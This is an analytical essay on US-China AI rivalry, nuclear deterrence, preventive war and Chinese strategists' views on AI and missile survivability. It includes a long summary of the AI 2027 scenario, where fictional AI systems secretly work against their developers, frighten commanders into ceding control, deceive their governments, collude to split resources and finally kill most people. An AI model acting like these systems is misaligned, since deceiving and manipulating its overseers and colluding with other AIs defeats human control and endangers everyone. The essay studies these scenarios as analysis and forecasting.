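Suppose a Chinese leader rates the harm of subjugation at 60 points and nuclear war at 100. The United States offers a deal. If the United States keeps its promises, China loses some power and status, a harm of 15 points if the deal leaves its domestic politics alone or 30 if it requires political changes at home. If the United States breaks its promises, China is subjugated. The leader could instead order an attack that has a 50 percent chance of restoring equality. If the attack fails, China is subjugated. The expected harm of attacking is 30 points, before counting the risk of nuclear war.

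| Chance that the United States keeps its promises | Acceptable nuclear risk if the deal offers noninterference | Acceptable nuclear risk if the deal requires political changes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None, the deal is better | 3% |
| 70% | None, the deal is better | 9% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% | 24% |
| 0% | 30% | 30% |

*Invented figures. Each percentage point of nuclear risk adds one point of expected harm.*

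If the deal promises noninterference, the leader should accept it when the chance that the United States will keep its word is at least two in three. If the deal requires political changes, even a leader who fully trusts the United States would value it only as much as an attack with no nuclear risk. Generous terms and credible promises therefore achieve much of what Aschenbrenner expects from a display of strength. A larger American lead might make the attack less likely to succeed, but it would also give the United States less reason to keep its promises later.

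Katzke and Futerman think a rival's leader would have options between surrender and all-out nuclear war, and might launch a limited attack on data centres and chip plants with malware, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. The leader might expect the United States to hold back from full retaliation, since Americans also want to avoid nuclear war. Non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because using them would seem less likely to provoke a nuclear response. Katzke and Futerman note that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes, and that China's arms build-up has cast some doubt on its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

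China could also refuse the offer without violence. If its missiles could still survive an attack, it could keep its government, reject the safety rules and continue its own AI programme. Aschenbrenner leaves out this option because he expects those missiles to become useless. If Fearon is right that they won't, China would have much less reason to gamble, but the United States also couldn't make China accept the deal.

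This is roughly what happened the first time the United States made such an offer. In 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy and said it would eventually give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms and tested a bomb three years later.

Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation system as proof that leading and then sharing can work. That system persuaded many countries not to build nuclear weapons, but it took shape in the 1960s, when both superpowers already had large arsenals, and it never required the main rival to disarm. China joined the non-proliferation treaty only in 1992, as a recognised nuclear power. The precedent is therefore much better evidence that Brazil or Poland would accept an AI bargain than that China would.

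A bid for dominance could provoke China even if it failed. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers possible outcomes of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and describes extreme escalation as the typical one. In one of its examples, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but never gets a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the project as a severe escalation because the United States tried to gain a monopoly.

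### Trouble before any offer

China and the United States might reach a nuclear crisis before either was clearly winning the AGI race. Besides preventive war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways AI development could weaken nuclear deterrence. The two familiar ones are that AI could reveal where missiles and submarines are, and that it could rush or distort military decisions in a crisis.

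They also worry about autonomous weapons such as drone swarms, which could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. The victim might put up with several attacks and then threaten a much larger response. Fast autonomous weapons could also disable command posts or nuclear weapons.

The drone swarms are the most troubling of these for a strategy of dominance. Amodei raises the reverse case in a footnote, where he says it is unclear whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons against a swarm that had a good chance of conquering it. An attacker might therefore gamble that it wouldn't. If a democracy can't be sure of its own threshold for using nuclear weapons, it has little chance of knowing China's. A coalition that used drones to "contain" an autocracy might cross that threshold without meaning to.

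AI could create all three dangers without a race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes them worse by increasing tension and leaving less time to negotiate limits. They seem right about the time, though a country that slowed down alone might still face a rival's drones and surveillance.

### What if restraint is not returned?

Supporters of dominance reply that losing could be worse than the risks of racing. Aschenbrenner notes that past dictatorships eventually ended, but argues that a ruler with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, detect every dissenter, and make coups and revolutions impossible. If that ruler also dominated other countries, no outside power would be left to help the opposition. Amodei fears a global totalitarian dictatorship for much the same reasons.

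Proponents of these strategies also doubt that China would follow an American example of restraint. Amodei argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that nobody has a convincing way to make them stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race no matter what, and they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they saw little evidence that China was racing to AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still did not think it was bent on racing to superintelligence. An American race might therefore bring about the competition it was meant to win. But China's current policy is only weak evidence of what it would do once AGI seemed close.

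After allowing for the risks of a race and the difficulty of gaining a decisive lead, they give each country these payoffs:

| This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

*Payoffs to one country in* Against racing to AGI*, before the gains from deterrence and cooperation.*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but even this ranking poses a problem for their argument. A country that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so racing would never be a mistake if the rival's choice were fixed.

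The case for restraint therefore depends on how much one country's choice changes the other's. If we take the numbers literally, restraint is the better choice only if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. If China were 90 percent likely to race when the United States does, American restraint would have to bring that below 60 percent. A smaller reduction would be enough if a shared race were worse than the table implies, for example because it had a high chance of ending in nuclear war or human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory.

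Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race are great enough to create a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone and so races only if it expects the other to. RAND's model produces the same pattern when the shared harm is high. Governments would then need a way to check on each other more than a way to punish cheating.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. This was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, because companies might reach superintelligence by steadily improving the coding agents they already sell, as MIRI's analysis suggests. Inspectors would then have no separate project to look for. Katzke and Futerman also suggest that the United States could keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence,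 but China might not be able to tell whether it was doing one or the other.

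## How does AI 2027 depict escalation between the United States and China?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about what the US and Chinese governments might do in the last months of an AGI race, a question that arguments about dominance leave open. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

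AI 2027 follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The story was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and started again, and the rewritten version is now the "race" ending. A more hopeful "slowdown" ending, added later, branches off in October 2027. AI 2027 presents both endings as forecasts and recommends neither. At publication, its most likely single year for AGI was 2027, though its median estimates were somewhat later.

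AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises forced concrete choices about what each side would do, but readers can't tell which of the governments' moves in the story came from the players.

### A theft and a failed reply

In AI 2027's account of mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary begins merging the country's AI research into one effort and sends most new chips to a huge site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some Party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan. Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect only one chance, so they have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

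In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. They use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers, copy about 4 percent of the model from each, and finish in under two hours. A monitoring program detects the transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House.

The US president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because the Tianwan site, which by then holds 40 percent of China's AI computing power, has no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, but the crisis goes no further. AI 2027 explains why the cyberattacks fail but not why the president accepts the failure. He may have seen little to gain from escalating, since bombing DeepCent would not get the model back and OpenBrain still had twice as much computing power.

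### Strike plans and nuclear fears

By August 2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times faster and DeepCent's 10 times faster. DeepCent is only two months behind, but in two months OpenBrain now makes about as much progress as human researchers would make in four years.

In AI 2027, American defence officials worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and that a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". The White House concentrates on winning the race, and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort if the American lead is threatened. Such an attack would be close to the one that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely, in which the leading state uses force to stay ahead.

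In AI 2027, American diplomats ask whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI threatened to overturn deterrence. They consider an arms control treaty, but the administration would rather increase its lead. China's leaders want a treaty because they expect to lose the race, but their approaches to American diplomats fail. In Beijing, doves suggest getting into an American data centre to steal another model and hawks want action against Taiwan, but neither group gets its way.

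OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. In October, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would lose the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with missiles or bombs, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme. The committee votes 6–4, and the scenario has a different ending depending on which side wins.

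### The race ending

If the committee keeps Agent-4, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain by November. The General Secretary understands that American AI could soon bring down his government, and Chinese researchers have made him afraid of losing control of AI. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. Most of the American public supports talks, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

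This ought to be the most dangerous moment in the story, because China's leader fears the end of his regime and the United States has just refused his best offer. Katzke and Futerman would expect him to consider force, but AI 2027 never shows him doing so. When the story returns to China in 2028, the country has its own mildly superhuman AI.

That year Agent-5, OpenBrain's next system, convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries build new missiles and missile interceptors. AI 2027 lists other possible weapons, including a few thousand undersea drones that would follow enemy missile submarines and attack them all at once.

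In 2029, the two AIs propose to end the escalation by having both countries replace them with Consensus-1, a system the AIs design together. Consensus-1 is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

In *AI 2027*'s other branch, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a safer system, losing its lead as a result. The president merges the main American projects, giving OpenBrain half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent has. By December 2027, China's leaders fear that this advantage will become insurmountable. They want a mutual slowdown and are considering war if they can't get one. A footnote to this passage refers to the paper that proposed MAIM.

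Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. They agree on nothing, because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance.

Both sides also sabotage each other. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25 percent in December 2027 and 40 percent by February 2028, but China does not respond with force.

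In February, the president asks OpenBrain's new system, Safer-3, for advice. It warns that a race for outright victory could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. It also describes a compromise. The president chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight or that, if it does, the two countries can make a deal "before it goes nuclear." His confidence that he could stop the escalation in time is one of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash associate with going to war.

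By July 2028 both countries have superhuman AI. China's system, DeepCent-2, is secretly disloyal and offers a bargain to its American counterpart, Safer-4. The two divide the resources of space and write a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth, DeepCent-2 deceives Beijing, and both governments sign. Around 2030, Chinese AI systems sabotage the Chinese Communist Party's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the Party from power.

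### Is the peace argued or only narrated?

AI 2027 predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, but neither of its endings includes a war between the United States and China. It gives better reasons for peace when AI systems make the decisions than when people do.

In AI 2027, China's human leaders repeatedly hold back, with little explanation. They have nuclear missiles throughout, but they are never shown considering whether those missiles would survive an American attack or what a serious threat to use them might achieve. Russia, despite its large nuclear arsenal, does little more than hint at "strategic countermeasures". A Chinese ultimatum in November 2027 would have fitted the preceding events at least as well as China's silence.

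In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two countries' AIs compromise to avoid fighting each other. An appendix explains how a treaty could hold without trust. Each country would gradually replace its chips with new ones that can run only an AI designed to enforce the treaty. If one country cheated when the work was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the AI running on that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Once most of its chips were new, its own systems would track down any secret data centres.

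This is an attempt to solve the commitment problem. In Patell and Guest's model, having to fight a civil war against its own machines might be a large enough penalty to make a country's promise of restraint believable. The protection is weak at first, when few chips have been replaced, so the countries in the scenario can replace the most important ones early.

A bigger problem is that nuclear warheads don't need AI chips, so a government that kept its missiles and launch crews outside the new system could still threaten nuclear war to get out of the treaty. The scheme also requires someone to know how to make a superintelligence obey a treaty. In the race ending, nobody does, and the system kills the people it was meant to protect.

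Agent-5 could probably attempt a coup in late 2027, but it prefers to gain power slowly, partly because people still have nuclear weapons and might use them to stop it.

### Advisers that frighten and reassure

Safer-3 honestly warns the president about the risk of nuclear war, and he takes the risk anyway. Agent-5's advice does more harm because Agent-5 seeks more control over the armed forces, and frightened commanders are willing to give it that control.

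Scaring generals into giving up control would be risky even for an AI that wanted to avoid war, because generals who became too afraid might attack first. AI 2027 assumes that superhumanly persuasive AIs could keep fear at the right level in Washington and Beijing at the same time. Less capable systems might be good at raising the alarm well before they were good at calming people down.

The story is more convincing about how hard it would be to warn a rival about its own AI. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats correctly tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving them. China suspects a trick and refuses to let the Americans examine the AI. The Americans suggest tests that China could run itself, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that it may have rigged the results, and the two sides make no progress. The same distrust could make it hard for one government to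 convince another that an AI-generated warning of a nuclear attack was false.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, also has AI systems competing for power. Published in early 2026, it gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind and leaves Agent-4 running. A comment on the scenario's LessWrong copy describes another treaty that Consensus-1 enforces, limiting Agent-4 to 25 percent of the resources in space and an AI called Deep-2 to 50 percent.

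### Scott Alexander on the pressure to attack

Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, discusses preventive war in blunter terms than those used in the scenario. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post that gives only his own views, he compares superintelligence to an early nuclear monopoly. He argues that a country about to come second can surrender or try something desperate, and that the country that comes first has a strong incentive to use its advantage immediately, perhaps for a bloodless regime change, before its rival catches up.

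He imagines that everyone knows the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then consider attacking American data centres, though the danger might also persuade both sides to make a deal. He leaves readers to decide how likely a deal is. The race ending describes almost the same situation in November 2027, with a three-month gap and a desperate Chinese leader, but China does not attack and the two sides do not make a deal.

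Alexander's analogy exaggerates what a nuclear monopoly can do. He writes that a country willing to use nuclear weapons automatically wins every conflict with one that has none. Yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans responded with an airlift. American leaders were unwilling to use the bomb, and the Soviets acted as though they knew that. China might similarly doubt that the United States would use superintelligence against it, although a weapon that could overthrow a government without killing anyone would be more tempting to use.

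In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its forecasts with a proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal calls for a deal among all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Superintelligence would then take perhaps a decade to develop instead of one year. The slowdown resembles the pause that the American president rejects in the race ending of *AI 2027*, but it allows much more time to build a verification system before either side is desperate.

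### Taiwan as a separate route to war

A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons unrelated to AI, before the United States or China is close to superintelligence. China claims the island, and a declaration of independence or a collision at sea could start a conflict. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China is already preparing to invade Taiwan when its leaders start considering war over AI. *AI 2027* depicts forces gathering around the island but no war there, so it does not explore how such a war would change the AI race.

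Taiwan's chip industry gives both countries more reason to fight and could make each willing to accept more risk in a nuclear crisis. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China could therefore slow American AI by blockading the island, without attacking the United States itself. Because the United States depends on these chips, its president might also accept more risk to defend Taiwan.

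A blockade would work slowly, though. In the scenario's August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing and China has 10 percent. Suppose these shares represent 70 and 10 units, and each would normally grow by half in six months. If the Americans lost 80 percent of their new chips, they would have 77 units instead of 105, about a quarter less than planned but still more than five times China's 15. Seizing Taiwan could help China in a race that lasted years, but would probably come too late to stop an American breakthrough expected within months.

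American export controls could make a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories more attractive to China. As long as Chinese companies depend on Taiwan's chips, such a war would hurt them too. In AI 2027, Huawei's chips already supply about half of the computing China adds in the year to mid-2026, and most of the rest is smuggled or legally imported. Tighter controls would slow China down, but China would also lose less if the factories were destroyed.

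A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear even if nobody was thinking about superintelligence, because American attacks on missile bases in mainland China might make Chinese leaders fear for their nuclear forces. Bombing data centres would also be a smaller escalation for countries already at war, as Iran showed in March 2026.

### Is AI progress overtaking the story?

The events that *AI 2027* places in 2027 and later are still in the future. For most of 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought AI was progressing more slowly than their scenario predicted. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*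 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts only slightly.

They changed much more on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The story does not reach that level until five months later.

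All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

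METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The estimate also concerns only the speed of research at one company, so being five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure does not make a Chinese theft or an American strike plan more likely to happen as the scenario describes.

The new forecasts could still affect what leaders believe. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, though Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) brought the warnings to readers who work in government and defence.

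Governments would have less time to react, and each month of delay would matter more. Leaders might need three months, for example, to confirm an intelligence report and agree on a response.

| Date in the story | Speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms | Human research time equivalent to three months |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 4 times | 1 year |
| June 2027 | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| August 2027 | 25 times | about 6 years |
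| September 2027 | 50 times | 12.5 years |

*Calculated from the speeds in* AI 2027*, assuming that each stays constant for three months.*

Leaders who waited until the equivalent of August in AI 2027 would be responding to an AI system that was already obsolete. They would probably use options already available to them, such as cyberweapons, missiles and direct talks. In the scenario, replacing chips to enforce a treaty takes several months even with superhuman AI in charge, and an invasion of Taiwan would also need long preparation.

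Both governments could give themselves better options by agreeing on inspections and emergency communications while AI is still making research only twice as fast, not 25 times as fast.

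## How do Chinese strategists see AI and the survival of China's nuclear forces?

Chinese strategists have been asking for decades whether China's missiles would survive an American attack, a question China's leaders never ask in *AI 2027*. Many of these strategists think AI will make the missiles less likely to survive. They write mostly about sensors, drones and hacking, and very little about superintelligence.

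### A minimum that can grow

The Chinese government sets out its official position in a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). It restates its no-first-use pledge and promises to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. It is improving their survivability, early warning, command and control, speed of response and ability to get past missile defences. The government complains that missile defence and military AI are changing the balance between offence and defence, and accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority.

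Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expects the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal and the thinking behind it. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, notes that US intelligence believes China has put long-range missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

China can expand its arsenal and still call it a minimum, because the minimum depends on how much of the force an attack would destroy. If China wanted 30 warheads to survive and expected an attacker to destroy 90 percent, it would need 300. If better American targeting raised the losses to 95 percent, it would need 600.

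Li Bin, an arms control expert at Tsinghua University, doubts that "minimum deterrence" describes Chinese nuclear strategy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), he thinks the strategy's purpose is to counter nuclear coercion, the use of nuclear threats to force concessions from China. On this view, AI that seemed able to disarm China would be a problem even if no American president intended to attack, because the threat alone could force concessions.

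### How uncertain is enough?

For most of its nuclear history, China had too few weapons to be sure of retaliating. In *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing asks why so small a force would deter anyone. Wu's answer relies on "first strike uncertainty", the probability that an attacker who tries to disarm China will suffer nuclear retaliation anyway. Wu asks how much of this uncertainty is enough to deter an attack, rather than how many weapons are enough, which was the question American and Soviet planners asked.

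China's early leaders had modest aims for their nuclear forces. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the nuclear and missile programmes, wanted a "rudimentary means of counter strike", and in 1983 Deng Xiaoping called the weapons symbolic. Wu concludes from the historical record that foreign governments believed China could retaliate once it had mobile, concealable missiles that could reach them. Those governments could rarely find out whether a deployed missile worked, so they probably assumed it did.

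China relied heavily on concealment. Wu writes that crews kept mobile missiles in underground shelters in peacetime and would disperse them if they had warning of war. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, with no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. But he also notes that a surprise attack could trap the missiles in their shelters, that a DF-21 launch unit needed six trucks, and that crews could fire only from sites they had surveyed beforehand. Weaknesses like these would help an AI system find the missiles in satellite images.

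Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack in 1984 or an American one in 2000 or 2010. That ability was far from assured, so Wu infers that China needs very little certainty to consider its deterrent effective. This inference fits what Nie and Deng said. The results are weaker evidence that uncertainty deterred the Soviet Union and the United States, since they may have had no good reason to attack in those years.

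Wu also argues that uncertainty calms both sides, because each knows its own weaknesses but tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate. AI could remove this calming effect by giving American leaders a more accurate picture of China's forces.

He quotes a rule from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, who thought a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that it would take a 95 percent chance to reassure America's European allies. Washington and Beijing could likewise react differently to the same odds. If AI cut the chance of Chinese retaliation from 95 to 50 percent, the remaining risk should still deter an American president from attacking. But Chinese leaders would see a 50 percent chance of being disarmed, and might take risks to reduce it.

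Li no longer thinks that hiding the size of the arsenal is enough. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, he explains that China once relied on "quantitative ambiguity", refusing to disclose how many weapons it had. As American detection improved, China turned to submarines and mobile missiles. The United States then worked on finding those too, by strengthening its submarine detection in the South China Sea and the Pacific and trying to develop satellites to monitor mobile launchers.

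### What Chinese authors think AI could do

*Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) translates many passages from Chinese military and academic writing. Some of the Chinese writers expect AI to find, identify and track hidden launchers well enough to threaten a country's ability to retaliate. One argues that even if retaliation remained possible, AI could make it less credible, which would put leaders under more pressure to strike first or lead them to build more dangerous weapons to compensate.

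Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a 2025 *Global Review* article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao on how American military AI affects China. He describes the fear that American surveillance could locate Chinese launchers on land and at sea, long-range conventional or nuclear weapons could destroy them, and AI-assisted missile defence could intercept any missiles that China still managed to launch.

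Conventional weapons could destroy nuclear forces without a nuclear attack. An article by Alex Richter for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, names several Chinese authors who have written about this threat. Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, warned in 2018 that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. A 2021 opinion article in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, described drone swarms that could get through air defences and strike first, leaving one side with "unilaterally assured destruction". Such an attack would put great strain on China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because leaders who kept it might lose their deterrent without ever being allowed to use it.

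Some Chinese analysts expect cheap underwater drones to watch the narrow passages that submarines use and follow any submarine they detect. China has six missile submarines and the United States has 14. According to a scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations, China's also perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. For its part, China has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world, according to a study Yuan quotes.

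Li reports that missile defence alarms Chinese experts most. The United States would need to stop only the missiles that survived an American first strike, so a modest improvement in targeting can make a weak defence very valuable. Suppose China had 300 warheads that could reach the United States, and American defences could stop ten. If a first strike destroyed 90 percent of the warheads, the defences would face 30 and most would get through. If AI-assisted targeting raised the losses to 97 percent, the defences would face nine and might stop them all.

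This helps explain the Chinese reaction to the American Golden Dome plan. Li cites Guo Xiaobing, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, who noted that the United States had never before said publicly that a homeland defence system was meant to counter rivals of similar strength.

Chinese authors also fear cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders. According to Richter, analysts at the military's National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that leaders might feel pressure to launch before they knew who was responsible. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (Jiang, 2026) connects this fear to American plans to disable enemy missiles before launch by hacking or jamming them. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University and co-author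 of the *Global Review* article, adds that attackers could reach command networks through satellites and their ground stations.

### The Chinese sceptics

Other Chinese authors think AI will change little about nuclear deterrence. In one passage of Su and Yuan's collection, the writer accepts that AI will transform conventional war, but not that it can fundamentally reduce the ability of American, Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons to survive an attack or get through defences. Another author expects enough weapons to survive for retaliation to remain devastating, and so sees no reason for any major power to strike first.

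Richter summarises a 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* that gives practical reasons to doubt that drones threaten the survival of nuclear forces. Drones with conventional explosives are poor weapons against hardened silos, and they have less range than ballistic missiles. Mountains and caves protect mobile launchers, and no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the oceans.

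These objections resemble James Fearon's, and most still look sound. The one about drones is the weakest, because a drone could find a launcher for a missile to destroy. The sceptics also wrote before the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. AI Frontiers describes a months-long hunt in that war, in which Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones found them. Yuan notes that the first hours of strikes killed much of Iran's top leadership. China is far larger and much better defended than Iran, but a Chinese planner could no longer be as confident in citing the failed Scud hunt of 1991 as evidence that mobile launchers are hard to find.

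The killing of Iran's leaders may be the more worrying precedent. China's government describes its nuclear command as highly centralised, and AI Frontiers reports that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a launch. This makes an unauthorised launch less likely but gives an attacker a reason to target him. Jiang mentions experts who think AI will make rapid "decapitation" possible, so that the side that strikes first wins. He asks whether either country could accept that way of thinking, and argues that ordinary deterrence will keep working as long as a country's second strike stays reliable.

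### How close are these authors to power?

Only the white paper states the Chinese government's position. *PLA Daily* is an official newspaper, but its opinion articles are not statements of policy. Scholars at the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology work for the military, but commanders do not necessarily agree with what they publish in journals. Jiang and Wu are university academics, and the publisher of Jiang's paper presents it as the author's own opinion.

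The Chinese government also influences what appears in print. It has said a lot about AI in general, but Richter finds it opaque about its nuclear build-up and its plans for using AI in nuclear systems. He warns that studies of published texts are therefore of limited use for predicting what it will do. Still, alarmed authors and sceptics disagree openly, which suggests that Beijing has not imposed a single position on the subject.

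Some of these texts are also weaker evidence of Chinese thinking than they seem. Su and Yuan note that two analysts in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, based their account of nuclear uses for AI on an article by the Western scholar James Johnson. A Western reader who finds familiar fears in a Chinese journal may therefore be reading a summary of Western work. The Chinese writers may still believe what they repeat, but such articles can't each be counted as an independent judgement.

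Li suspects that the Americans who attend nuclear talks tend to favour strategic stability but cannot stop their government from building weapons that undermine it. The Chinese scholars at these talks may have just as little influence over China's missile programme.

### A bigger force and faster warning

CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study of texts published mainly between 2017 and 2022, found growing concern that new military technology was making China's small deterrent fragile. China's actions are better evidence than these texts of how seriously its leaders take the danger, and China expanded its arsenal over roughly the same period. Better American sensors and missile defences are a plausible reason for the expansion, but China could also want more weapons for status or to back up threats over Taiwan.

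Wu listed four ways to make retaliation certain instead of just possible: building a large arsenal, keeping at least one very quiet submarine at sea, launching silo-based missiles on warning of an attack, and keeping mobile missiles constantly and randomly on the move. China has since made progress on several of these, with more warheads, more silos and a fleet of missile submarines. The US Defense Department believes China is also building sensors that would let it launch before an enemy warhead exploded.

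Launching on warning is hard to reconcile with China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China could argue that it was only responding to an attack already on its way, but if the warning was false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it had kept its pledge.

AI could separate false alarms from real ones more quickly. Richter cites analysts in China's *Journal of Intelligence* who also want it to suggest responses to commanders. Others worry that there is too little good data to train such a system and that an enemy could feed it false information. Su and Yuan find that the experts and officers they read broadly agree that AI should only assist in decisions at this level. SIPRI (2026) reports that AI is improving China's command, surveillance and reconnaissance.

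The recommendations for surviving an attack are more conventional. Chinese analysts want missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences, backup communication networks, and systems whose layout is hard for an enemy to map. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts also regard no first use as a protection against AI, because a country that never plans to fire first needs a simpler command system and can take more time to decide. The policy works only if the country's leaders, launch crews and communications survive the first attack, and the alarmed authors doubt that they would.

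### Does Beijing expect a breakthrough?

Chinese strategists can fear for their nuclear forces without believing in AGI. Better image recognition, cheaper drones and automated hacking would be enough to cause most of the problems they describe. So even if American officials convinced Beijing that superintelligence was decades away, the danger of panic in a crisis would remain. But a preventive attack on American AI projects would require Chinese leaders to believe that a decisive breakthrough was near.

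There is good evidence that Chinese policy has concentrated on using AI throughout the economy. In Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), a summary of a January panel, Professor Gong Ke says the government's "AI+" plan emphasises adoption instead of AGI. The plan aims for 70 percent use of AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* jokes that "AI+" means AI plus anything except AGI. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a participant in many international expert meetings writes that official Chinese statements are more cautious than the intense American debate. Michael Mazarr's essay for RAND adds that Chinese experts see a long-term advantage in spreading open-source models worldwide, even if those models are less powerful.

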